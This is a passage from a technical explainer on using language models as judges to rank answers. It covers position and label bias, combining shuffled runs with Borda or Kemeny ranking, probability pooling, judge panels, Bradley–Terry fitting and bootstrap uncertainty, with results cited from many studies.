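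### Shuffling a whole list

Search researchers test listwise rankers by shuffling the input passages. Pradeep and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and RankZephyr, using six random orders of the top 100 passages for each query. The table gives nDCG@10 on TREC DL19.

| Source of the passages | Input order alone | GPT-3.5, search order | GPT-3.5, shuffled | RankZephyr, search order | RankZephyr, shuffled |
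|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong neural search | 73.1 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| Keyword search | 50.6 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 74.2 | 73.8 |

GPT-3.5 scored 75.0 when it reranked passages in the order the strong search engine supplied, but that order alone scored 73.1. When the passages were shuffled first, GPT-3.5 scored 60.3. Much of its original score came from leaving good passages near the top. Chatbot answers in arbitrary order don't offer this advantage, so the shuffled score is the better guide for ranking them.

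RankZephyr lost only 1.5 points, probably because its training data included shuffled lists. However, mean average precision, which here counts relevant passages anywhere in the top 100, fell from 0.491 to 0.429 for RankZephyr and from 0.473 to 0.340 for GPT-3.5. The sliding window is a likely cause, because it can leave relevant passages far down the list.

The starting order can also affect rankings built from pairwise comparisons. Zeng and colleagues sorted 100 passages from 100 different starting orders. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average normalised Kendall distance between pairs of rankings was 0.33 for bubble sort and 0.16 for heapsort. Unrelated rankings would average 0.5.

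Despite these differences, nDCG@10 had a standard deviation of less than one point with either algorithm, probably because most of the disagreement was about irrelevant passages near the bottom.

The choice of sorting algorithm matters most when the starting order is bad. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the keyword-search order with the reverse of the ranking obtained by comparing every pair, GPT-4's nDCG@10 fell from 72.0 to 39.6 with bubble sort, but only from 73.5 to 72.7 with heapsort. The judge was the same in both cases, so a large change after shuffling may come partly from the sorting procedure.

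### Changing the labels

Swapping two answers normally changes their labels as well as their positions, because the first answer is always labelled A and the second B. A judge that seems to favour the first answer may instead favour the letter A. To separate the effects of position and label, a program can swap the answers while the labels stay in order, then keep the answers in place and change only the labels.

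In *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models*, Na, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on search passages in windows of 20. The table gives the change in nDCG@10, averaged over three test sets. Both rankers started from about 65.

| Change to the prompt | RankZephyr | FIRST |
|---|---|---|
| Passages shuffled | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Passages reversed | −0.3 | −5.9 |
| Identifiers shuffled | −3.7 | −2.1 |
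| Identifiers reversed | −5.3 | −2.7 |

RankZephyr handled reordered passages well but lost 5.3 points when the passages stayed in place and were numbered from 20 down to 1. It was trained on shuffled passages that were probably always numbered from 1 up, so it may have learned to rely on [1] coming first. In that case, the loss would come more from the unfamiliar format than from a bias toward certain numbers.

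FIRST lost only 2.7 points when the identifiers were reversed, even though it ranks by their logits, and 5.9 points when the passages were reversed. Reading the logits avoids errors in writing the list, but the order of the prompt still affects the logits.

A developer who uses an ordinary model as the judge should keep the labels in their usual order and shuffle only the answers, because random labels would also test how well the judge handles an odd prompt.

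### Which prompt formats suffer most

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-4o's preferences among a list of answers followed the answers' positions in the prompt. The table shows the absolute Spearman correlation between the difference in two answers' positions and the judge's preference between them. A value of 0 means there is no steady upward or downward trend with position.

| What the program reads | Nectar | RM-Bench | MT-Bench |
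|---|---|---|---|
| A list written directly | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| A list written after pairwise verdicts | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| The pairwise verdicts | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.033 |

GPT-4o favoured earlier answers in every format, but all the correlations were small. Direct lists were the most biased but also the most accurate, so choosing a less biased format would have meant more wrong verdicts.

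For ordinary pairwise comparison, Wang and colleagues measured how far GPT-4o's preference moved, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the two answers were swapped. On RewardBench, the average change was almost the same with a written explanation (0.086) as without one (0.087). The average squared change, which gives more weight to large shifts, was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. A complete reversal on about 8% of pairs, with hardly any movement on the rest, would produce the two figures for judging with an explanation. Without one, the shifts were smaller but affected more pairs. Writing an explanation seems to turn the judge's slight preference for one position into a strong one.

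Scoring each answer in its own prompt removes order effects between candidates, because the prompt contains no other answers. Putting two answers in one scoring prompt reintroduces order effects. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average change between orders was 0.163 even without an explanation.

Separate scores still vary from run to run. In the earlier example, the judge gave E a score of 8, 7 or 6 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and gave A the same scores with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If the program samples one score for each, E ranks above A 45% of the time, the two tie 42% of the time, and A ranks above E 13% of the time. Calculating the mean scores from the probabilities removes this sampling noise. The means still vary slightly between server runs, and if the judge writes an explanation before scoring, they also vary with the explanation.

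## Combining repeated runs into one ranking

When a judge's ranking changes from run to run, a program can collect several rankings and combine them. Combining only removes errors that differ between runs, so it matters what the program varies. It can vary the order of the candidates, the sampled text, the wording of the prompt or the judge itself.

Repeating the same order makes the verdict more stable but doesn't remove position bias. Suppose again that, in the ice example, the judge always picks E over A when E comes first, but picks A 70% of the time when A comes first. If every prompt lists A first, a majority of 25 calls picks A about 98% of the time. With 12 calls in each order, E gets all 12 votes when it comes first and about three or four when A does, so A can't win.

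*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 prompts, each with four answers from which the judge had to pick the most factual. Combining runs with the answers in seven different orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. Repeating runs in the original order did not reliably improve either judge's accuracy.

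The final figures average three sets of seven runs, so they compare 21 calls with a single call. GPT-5.4 improved on 21 prompts and got worse on 5. Claude improved on 17 and got worse on 7, a difference that could still be due to chance. In a separate test with one set of runs, GPT-5.4 got most of its gain from three orders, while Claude's gain grew more gradually up to seven.

### Choosing the orders

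The cyclic rotations described earlier (ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD) put every candidate in each position once and need only as many runs as there are candidates. With five random shuffles instead, any given candidate has a 33% chance of never coming first. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest using rotations to extend their pairwise method to lists.

Rotating the list puts each answer in every position equally often, but it doesn't balance the order within each pair. A comes before B in four of the five orders and before E in only one. This can matter because *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chance of a model reversing two passages depended on the positions of both. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs in the middle of the list more often than pairs at the edges, while GPT-4 reversed pairs more often near the end.

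Adding the reverse of each of the five orders fixes the imbalance. In the resulting ten runs, every candidate appears twice in every position, and every pair appears five times in each order. The program must record which candidate each letter stood for in each run and translate the replies back before combining them.

### Average rank, Borda count and Kemeny ranking

The simplest method averages each candidate's rank across runs and sorts by the average. The Borda count gives a candidate n − r points for ranking r-th among n candidates, adds up the points over all runs and sorts by the total. For complete rankings, the two methods give the same order because the Borda total equals the number of runs times (n − average rank).

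The Kemeny ranking is the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to all the runs. To find it, a program first counts how many runs rank each candidate above each of the others. The total distance of a proposed order is the number of these pairwise rankings it contradicts.

The methods can disagree. Suppose three runs rank three new candidates A, B, C and two runs rank them B, C, A.

| Candidate | Ranks in the five runs | Average rank | Borda points |
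|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 6 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 7 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 | 2 |

Borda therefore gives the order B, A, C. For the Kemeny ranking, A beats both B and C by three runs to two, and B beats C in all five.

| Proposed order | Votes contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 |
| B, C, A | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 |
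| C, A, B | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, with a total distance of 4. Borda prefers B because A loses many points by coming last twice. Without C, the weakest candidate, A would get three points and B two, so Borda would put A first. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) lists this sensitivity to adding or removing a candidate as a weakness of Borda, but uses the method because small, consistent advantages add up.

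The Kemeny ranking always puts a candidate first if it ranks above each other candidate in a majority of runs. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, give another reason to use it. Suppose each run is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and each pair a run reverses makes that run less probable by the same factor. The Kemeny ranking is then the most likely true one. Using the same factor for every pair is crude for a judge, which confuses C and E more easily than C and D.

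Kemeny is hard to compute because there are so many possible orders, 3.6 million for ten candidates. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every long list. Short lists are easy in practice, and Tang and colleagues' program combined its runs in less than 0.05 seconds of processor time.

For long lists, a program can start from the Borda order and swap two neighbours whenever most runs rank them the other way round. Each swap lowers the total distance because it changes only the order of that pair. In the example, swapping B and A turns the Borda order into the Kemeny ranking. In other cases, the procedure may stop at an order that doesn't have the lowest total distance.

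Having several runs usually matters more than the method used to combine them. When Tang and colleagues combined 20 GPT-4 rankings of arithmetic expressions, Kendall tau (multiplied by 100) rose from 83.5 for a single run to 89.2 with Borda and 89.6 with Kemeny.

They also tried reciprocal rank fusion, a method from search that gives a candidate 1/(60 + r) points for place r. It achieved 93.5% of Kemeny's average gain. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) prefers it to Borda because agreement at the top of the list counts for more. But with only five candidates, the points fall in almost equal steps from 0.0164 to 0.0154, so the result will nearly always match Borda's.

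### When the runs form a cycle

Now suppose three runs give the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Every candidate has an average rank of 2 and three Borda points. Each of the three orders from the runs has a total distance of 4, and each of the other three possible orders has a total distance of 5, so there are three Kemeny rankings.

A judge that copies the order of the prompt would produce these runs under cyclic rotation. A three-way tie is then the right result, because the runs reflect only the prompt order. A program that returns the first Kemeny ranking it finds would hide the tie, so it should check for other rankings with the same distance.

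Outright cycles were rare in search. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare every pair of 100 passages and found an average of 79 cycles per query among 161,700 possible triples. About 4,450 more triples were inconsistent because of ties, for example when A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Cycles are probably more common among answers of similar quality, where each pairwise majority is narrow.

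### Partial rankings

If a run returns only C > A > E, how to treat B and D depends on why they are missing, as with a single reply. If they belong below the others, each gets rank 4.5, or 0.5 Borda points. If the judge skipped them by mistake, the run contains no information about them.

Average rank works poorly when the judge omits candidates by mistake, because it treats third out of three the same as third out of five. One fix is to replace a candidate's rank r in a list of m with (m − r)/(m − 1), the share of the other listed candidates it beat. But a candidate that happens to appear only alongside weak ones will still score too high.

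Kemeny does not require this conversion. For each pair, the program counts only the runs that list both candidates. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes this approach as more robust to incomplete evaluations. Suppose all ten runs list C, A and E, but only four also list B and D, and three of those four rank D above B. D then beats B three to one. Adding B and D to the six incomplete replies in prompt order could reverse that result.

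The program should also report how many runs compared each pair of candidates. If no run lists both candidates, their relative order depends entirely on comparisons with other candidates. Dropping a failed run unbalances the rotation, so the program should retry it with the same candidate order before dropping it.

### Permutation self-consistency

In 2023, Tang and colleagues introduced shuffling followed by Kemeny ranking as "permutation self-consistency". The name comes from self-consistency, an earlier method that samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Taking the most common answer works badly for rankings of long lists because every run may return a different ranking.

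The method was tested on lists with a known correct order. In three tasks, the models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, sorted ten words alphabetically, and put the sentences of a maths problem back in order. Each task had 100 lists, and each model ranked every list 20 times from random starting orders. The table shows Kendall tau, multiplied by 100, for the median single run and for the combined ranking.

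| Task | Mistral-7B, single | Mistral-7B, combined | GPT-3.5, single | GPT-3.5, combined | GPT-4, single | GPT-4, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 34.7 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| Words | 55.3 | 74.2 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 92.0 |
| Sentences | 46.7 | 65.3 | 82.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 90.5 |

For GPT-4, the improvement on expressions cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 3.7 to about 2.3 of the 45 in a list. The combined ranking generally beat the best of the 20 runs. Current models can probably sort such lists almost perfectly, but Huang and colleagues' results show that shuffling still helped strong judges in 2026.

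On search passages, the gains depended on the set-up. When GPT-4 ranked 20 passages from a strong search engine in one prompt, nDCG@10 rose from 73.2 to 76.9 on the 2019 TREC test and from 72.0 to 78.5 on the 2020 test. With a sliding window over 100 passages from keyword search, the score rose by less than a point on each test. RankVicuna gained little on average and got slightly worse in two of four cases, probably because its training had already included shuffled lists.

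Averaged over the tasks, five runs gave about two thirds of the gain that twenty did, and improvement slowed sharply after five to ten. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.75 had almost no effect on most tasks but made results on sentence ordering much worse. The shuffled prompts already made the runs different enough. The runs are independent, so a program can send them all at once, and 20 parallel calls took at most 25% longer than one.

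### Errors that all the runs share

Tang and colleagues also proved that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes that each run gets a random subset of the candidates in the right relative order and arranges the rest at random. Any given pair is then more likely to be right than wrong. If the probability of an error is at most 1/2 − δ, then after m independent runs

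P(at least one pair has a wrong majority) ≤ n² × exp(−2mδ²)

For five candidates and a 20% error rate per pair, δ is 0.3 and the bound falls below 5% after 35 runs. With a 45% error rate, this takes about 1,250 runs. The bound is conservative, so fewer runs would normally be enough.

But the proof doesn't cover an error that the judge makes in most orders. With more runs, the majority converges on the answer the judge usually favors, even if it is the worse one. Suppose C is better than E, but the judge is biased towards long answers and puts E above C in 60% of runs. A majority of five runs then ranks the pair wrongly 68% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85% and a majority of 101 about 98%.

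Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether errors in repeated runs are independent. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 86% chance of picking the right answer in every run, a majority of seven would be wrong on about 1% of prompts, but the combined judgment was wrong on 8.7%. Some prompts evidently mislead the judge in most answer orders, regardless of how it ranks the answers.

A developer can run the same test on a few hundred labelled examples by plotting accuracy against the number of runs. Once the curve levels off, the remaining errors are mostly ones the runs share, so extra runs add little accuracy. Vardasbi and colleagues saw accuracy level off after about 24 calls per pair.

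### Pooling probabilities before deciding

Voting turns each run into a verdict and then counts the verdicts. If probabilities are available, the program can instead average them and decide once:

P(A is better) = (1/K) × Σₖ Pₖ(A is better)

where K is the number of runs. Suppose three runs give A probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 of being better than B. A wins the vote by two to one, but the average is 0.40, so pooling picks B. The vote treats two near-ties as equal to two firm verdicts.

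Pooling helped most with a weak judge. In the test by Wang and colleagues mentioned under ties, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench.

Voting does worse because it rounds each run to a verdict before combining the runs. When the program kept each run's average preference instead, RewardBench accuracy was 73.2% whether it combined the runs before or after averaging. GPT-4o gained at most about one point from pooling, presumably because its verdicts conflicted less often.

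Pooling also helped in search. Zeng and colleagues compared the passages' probabilities across the two orders instead of recording conflicting verdicts as ties. With bubble sort, this improved nDCG@10 for eight of nine models, and GPT-4's score rose from 72.0 to 74.6.

If a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, its probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that pooling them across runs gives nearly the same result as counting votes. Pooling can also let one run with an extreme probability outweigh several correct runs with less extreme ones.

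A judge that returns scores along with its ranking offers another kind of pooling. Huang and colleagues combined four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

consensus = 0.50 × average score + 0.25 × Borda points + 0.20 × share of first places + 0.05 × share of runs that noted suitable caution

They chose the weights by hand, and several other weightings also beat the single run. A developer without such scores can rely on the ranks alone.

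### Stopping early

Easy pairs don't need 24 calls. Vardasbi and colleagues ask the judge about a pair once in each order and stop as soon as the verdicts so far have a majority. If the votes are even, they ask again in both orders, up to 12 rounds. For E and A, a sequence could look like this:

| Round | E listed first | A listed first | Votes so far | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | A | 1–1 | Continue |
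| 2 | E | A | 2–2 | Continue |
| 3 | E | E | 4–2 | Stop, E wins |

The program stopped after six calls instead of 24. It can do this because, for nearly all pairs, the judge is stable in at least one of the two orders. The verdict with A first has just changed, so the order with E first is probably the stable one. If so, that order would give E 12 votes over the full 12 rounds. The other order has already given E one more, so A could get at most 11.

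With two possible verdicts, the rule amounts to asking in both orders each round until the two verdicts agree. If the judge always picks E when E comes first and picks it 30% of the time when it comes second, this takes 6.6 calls on average. The winning margin is always two votes, so the number of rounds is a better sign of how close the pair was.

Vardasbi and colleagues needed an average of 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair, depending on the model and the task. This was 81% fewer than the full vote's 24 calls, with the same accuracy. Asking once in each order took even fewer calls but was clearly less accurate. The rule repeats the full vote's mistakes because it only predicts the result of that vote.

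A second version also limits the number of rounds for each pair. It estimates the gap g between the two candidates' shares of the votes and allows at most (1 − g) × 12 + 1 rounds. If g is 0.75, the limit is four rounds. If neither candidate has a majority when the limit is reached, the program records a tie. The judge outputs a confidence level with each verdict, and a linear model estimates g by converting differences in confidence into differences in votes.

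This version used 87% fewer calls than the full vote and was slightly less accurate than the simple rule. The saving is probably smaller for a single project, because the linear model needs training data. Vardasbi and colleagues fitted it on 10% of the pairs, with 24 calls each. Including those calls would bring the average to at least 4.2 per pair, but most of the averages they report are below 3. The method makes more sense when a developer can fit the model once and reuse it on many pairs.

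### Combining different judges

A second judge may not share the first one's errors, which makes a panel of judges attractive. But different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so the nine judges provided 2.2 effective votes (n_eff). The first five provided 1.96, and adding more judges with the same φ could not raise the total above about 2.6.

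The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge matched the panel on this test and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also found only 2.0 effective votes when the panel chose between chatbot answers on RewardBench.

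Picking the best judge requires labelled data, though, and a panel can be a reasonable choice when there is none. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online products, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each judge alone. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, however, found that model family, prompt style and training seed explained little of the shared error. Choosing judges from different families is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

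Combining whole rankings gives similar results. Zeng and colleagues grouped nine models into three sets by size and combined each set's rankings with Borda count. The table shows nDCG@10 on search passages sorted by heapsort.

| Models | Single scores | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B | 70.3, 70.6, 59.8 | 71.3 |
| Flan-UL2, Vicuna-13B, Mixtral-8x7B | 73.0, 69.0, 70.9 | 73.1 |
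| Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 73.6, 71.2, 75.0 | 74.8 |

The combined ranking did nearly as well as the best model in each set or slightly better, and including the weak Gemma did little harm. With bubble sort, however, the combined ranking did worse than the best model every time.

Combining ranks is safer than combining raw scores, because a judge that spreads its scores widely would otherwise have more influence than one that gives mostly 8s and 9s. If the judges have different numbers of runs, the program should first make one ranking per judge and then combine those. Colombo and colleagues tested this two-step approach in a simulation with 20 tasks acting as judges. Averaging scores broke down after two to five tasks had their scores reversed, one-step Borda after five to ten, and two-step Borda after ten or eleven.

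### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

If the judge compares candidates in pairs, the simplest way to rank them is by win rate, which is the number of wins divided by the number of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. This works well if every pair is compared the same number of times. Otherwise, it favors candidates that faced weak opponents.

Suppose C beats E in 6 of 10 comparisons, E beats B in 9 of 10, and the judge never compares C with B. E's win rate is 65% (13 of 20) and C's is 60%. Sorting by win rate puts E first, even though C won most of their comparisons with each other.

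The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the opponents. It gives each candidate a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

The program chooses the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, by maximising the sum of wᵢⱼ × log P(i beats j) over all ordered pairs, where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. In the example, C's strength is log(6/4) = 0.41 above E's, and E's is log(9/1) = 2.20 above B's. C comes first, and the model predicts that it would beat B 93% of the time.

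The basic model does not allow for ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) either splits each tie into two half wins or uses the Davidson model, which has a separate parameter for how often ties occur. The basic model also fits an infinite strength to any candidate that wins every comparison. The toolkit in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes versions with a prior, which pulls extreme strengths back towards the middle.

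Bradley–Terry also can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, all three get the same strength. A developer should check for cycles in the table of verdicts before fitting the model.

A "soft" version counts the judge's probability of preferring i instead of a whole win. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025) uses this version, first averaging the probabilities from both orders to reduce position bias. It also describes a correction that takes less computation and adds one fixed advantage for a position, like home advantage in sport. This correction doesn't suit judges whose bias changes direction from pair to pair.

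Soft verdicts aren't always better. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that counting whole wins often matched or beat using probabilities when small judges ranked summaries. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat as the judge, the average correlation with human rankings was 0.36 for whole wins and 0.33 for probabilities. The likely cause is that the judges' probabilities for different pairs contradicted one another. The finding doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, which concerned two orders of the same pair, but it is a reason to test both versions.

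The model can also be used to choose which pair to compare next. Fathullah and Gales pick the pair whose order is most likely to be wrong given the comparisons so far, which favours candidates with similar and uncertain strengths. When Flan-T5 ranked 16 summaries by coherence, this method needed about 28 comparisons to reach 90% of the performance obtained with all 240, while an older selection rule needed about 83.

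### How certain the combined ranking is

A combined ranking doesn't show how much the runs agreed, so the program should also report how uncertain the ranking is. The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate this. If there are n runs, the program draws n of them at random with replacement, combines them into a new ranking, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. It can then report how often each candidate came first and how often each pair of candidates kept the order it had in the original combined ranking.

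Of the five runs from before, three ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. When five runs are redrawn at random from these with replacement, the Kemeny ranking puts A first in about 68% of draws, while Borda puts B first in about 66%. Five runs aren't enough to separate A and B under either method, so the disagreement between the methods matters less than it seemed. The order of B and C never changes, since B beat C in every run.

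The program can mark candidates as tied if their order changes in more than, say, 5% of the draws. The average normalised Kendall distance from the runs to the combined ranking is also useful, and is 4/15, or 0.27, for the Kemeny ranking here. With early stopping, the program has to work from complete comparisons, because the stopping rule determines how many votes each pair gets.

Resampling the runs shows whether more runs could change the order of these particular answers. To compare chatbots over a whole set of questions, the program should instead resample the questions, keeping all the runs for each question together. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measures a judge's stability by the average width of the bootstrap intervals for chatbots' win rates, but a judge with a strong, consistent bias would also have narrow intervals.

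Treating every vote as a separate observation makes a result look too certain. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs and 60% of the votes favour one chatbot, 1,000 independent votes would give a 95% interval of about 3 points on either side. If the judges always voted alike, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would be almost 10 points on either side. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and recommends treating each pair as one observation.

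Bradley–Terry models also provide an estimate of uncertainty, based on how sharply the fit worsens as the strengths change. Fathullah and Gales used this estimate to predict which rankings of summaries would agree better with people. For most of their models, the better ranking had the higher estimated certainty about 61 to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small sample of human rankings is still a more reliable check, because it can also reveal errors that every run shares.

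## The three methods compared on the same tasks

A fair comparison has one judge assess the same answers and changes only the method. Wang and colleagues came closest to this, using GPT-4o as the judge on MT-Bench, where six chatbots answered each of 160 prompts. As before, accuracy means agreement with unanimous human raters on pairs of answers. The last column shows how many calls it takes to rank six answers.

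| Method | No explanation | Explanation first | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, mean | 83.2% | 83.6% | 6 |
| Two scores in one prompt, mean | 86.8% | 86.3% | 30 |
| Pairwise verdicts, averaged probabilities | 85.9% | 87.3% | 30 |
| Direct ranking, written list | 86.8% | – | 1 |
| Direct ranking, averaged probabilities | 85.9% | – | 1 |

Asking for a ranked list in one call was about as accurate as comparing pairs in 30 calls, and roughly three points more accurate than scoring each answer separately. With about 1,100 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about one point. The lists, joint scores and pairwise verdicts are therefore too close in accuracy to rank, but separate scores probably did worse.

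Separate scores were better at showing how close a pair was. Wang and colleagues turn two score distributions into a preference by dividing the difference between the means by a measure of the spread, so uncertain scores give a preference near the middle. The mean squared error of these preferences was 0.097, compared with 0.133 for the probabilities along the list and 0.168 for the written list alone. A program could take the order from a list and use separate scores to decide which pairs to send to a person.

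On the other two data sets, direct lists reached 86.1% for Nectar and 69.9% for RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues report no separate scores there, so those results only compare ways of getting a list.

The Nectar labels are also GPT-4o's own pairwise judgments, so if GPT-4o favours long answers both when ranking lists and when comparing pairs, that shared bias raises its measured accuracy.

The experiment also does not test strict first-token ranking, because the probabilities it averages come from several positions in the list. The closest tests are from search, where RankZephyr lost five points when the program read only its first token, while models trained with FIRST matched models that write out the list.

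A smaller test also found little difference between lists and pairs. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) had a model rank 15 test cases from engineering design. The ranking from a single list call had a correlation of 0.864 with the reference ranking, and the ranking from 105 pairwise calls had a correlation of 0.854. With 15 items, swapping three pairs of neighbours could produce that difference. The list took 98 seconds and cost $0.02, while the pairs took 42 minutes and cost $0.47.

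### Advice for large and small judges

Wang and colleagues recommend that large judges such as GPT-4o compare answers in pairs without an explanation, or rank them directly in a list to save calls. For small judges such as Llama-3.1-8B, they recommend scoring each answer separately, also without an explanation. They believe only a strong judge can make good use of the extra context from seeing several answers together. They prefer the mean to the mode in every case.

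The RewardBench results support this. When the program used the mean, GPT-4o's best accuracy was 90.5% with pairwise verdicts and 88.0% with separate scores, while Llama's was 74.2% with pairwise verdicts and 79.3% with separate scores. The advice to skip the explanation is less certain for pairs, since GPT-4o did slightly better on MT-Bench when it wrote one. Wang and colleagues tested lists only with GPT-4o, so their advice for small judges comes from comparing scores and pairs.

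A later experiment, in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026), did include lists from small judges. It tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on most of RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. Each prompt comes with one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25%.

| Judge | Separate scores | Direct ranking | Pairwise comparison |
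|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 judges | 17.3% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 23.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.2% | 15.3% | 24.8% |

All three averages are worse than guessing, probably because many replies were unusable or gave several answers the same score. One judge with a billion parameters scored 1.7% with pairs, which is hard to explain by poor judgment alone. The experiment also capped every reply at 512 tokens, and Qwen3 models can reason at length. The lists from the two largest Qwen3 judges were right on less than 4% of the maths prompts, possibly because the replies reached the cap before they were finished. The table therefore probably measures how well small models handle each format as much as how well they judge.

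Lists no longer worked best when five of the judges had to pick the best of 16 answers, all written by the same model. Separate scores worked better than both lists and pairs, which sometimes gave worse results as the number of answers grew. Answers from one model resemble each other more than answers from many models do, and a list of 16 is harder to write than a list of four. So the advice to use separate scores with small judges is better supported for long lists of similar answers than for short lists of varied ones.

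### How much of the difference comes from ties

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot suitably uses what it knows about a user. Five judges evaluated 403 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. They picked the right answer 89.0% of the time when comparing the two directly, but gave it the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs when rating each answer separately from 1 to 5.

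Separate scoring gave both answers the same score in 35.9% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher score in only 1.1%. When the scores differed, the right answer scored higher 98% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct raises the accuracy of separate scoring to 81% and narrows its gap to pairwise comparison from 26 points to 8. Mean scores would probably separate many of the tied pairs and narrow the gap further.

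Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, asking it to pick the best of four answers and to rate each one from 1 to 10. They also found that judges often gave several answers the same rating. When the right answer tied for first place, they divided the point by the number of tied answers. They report only the better of the two results for each judge, so readers can't tell from the leaderboard which format worked better.

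A method that does better on isolated pairs may not do better on a larger set of answers. In Landesberg's small tests with four answers per prompt, scoring each answer separately picked better winners than comparing all six pairs.

### Answers rewritten to sound better

Pairwise comparison looks much worse when an answer's style changes. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. They then told a language model to rewrite the rejected answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or errors. For answer D, an assertive version might read "Ice is colder than the water, and cold things always rise. There is no doubt about this." If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted the pair as a flip.

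The preference flipped in about 35% of pairs with pairwise comparison and 9% with separate scores. The gap appeared with all four judges and all three styles. Flip rates ranged from 25.5% to 42.5% for pairwise comparison and from 7% to 12% for separate scores. The larger models were not clearly more resistant than the smaller ones.

These figures measure how far the judge departs from its own first verdict, not its accuracy. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, and a flip can correct a mistake if the judge had first rejected the better answer. MT-Bench answers also normally vary in style without anyone having deliberately polished the weaker one.

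A rough calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose pairwise verdicts are right on 87 of 100 ordinary pairs and separate scores on 83, close to the results for GPT-4o. Suppose also that restyling the rejected answer in every pair flips 35% of the pairwise verdicts and 9% of the verdicts from scores. If right and wrong verdicts flip equally often, accuracy falls to 61% for pairwise verdicts and 77% for separate scores. Separate scores would then be more accurate overall once about a fifth of the pairs contained a restyled answer. The exact share is unreliable because the calculation combines results from different judges.

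In another test, Tripathi and colleagues measured accuracy using prompts with three formatting rules. One answer followed all three, and the other broke one, two or three. With plain wording, both pairwise comparison and scoring usually found the better answer. When the faulty answer had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if that answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring accuracy barely changed.

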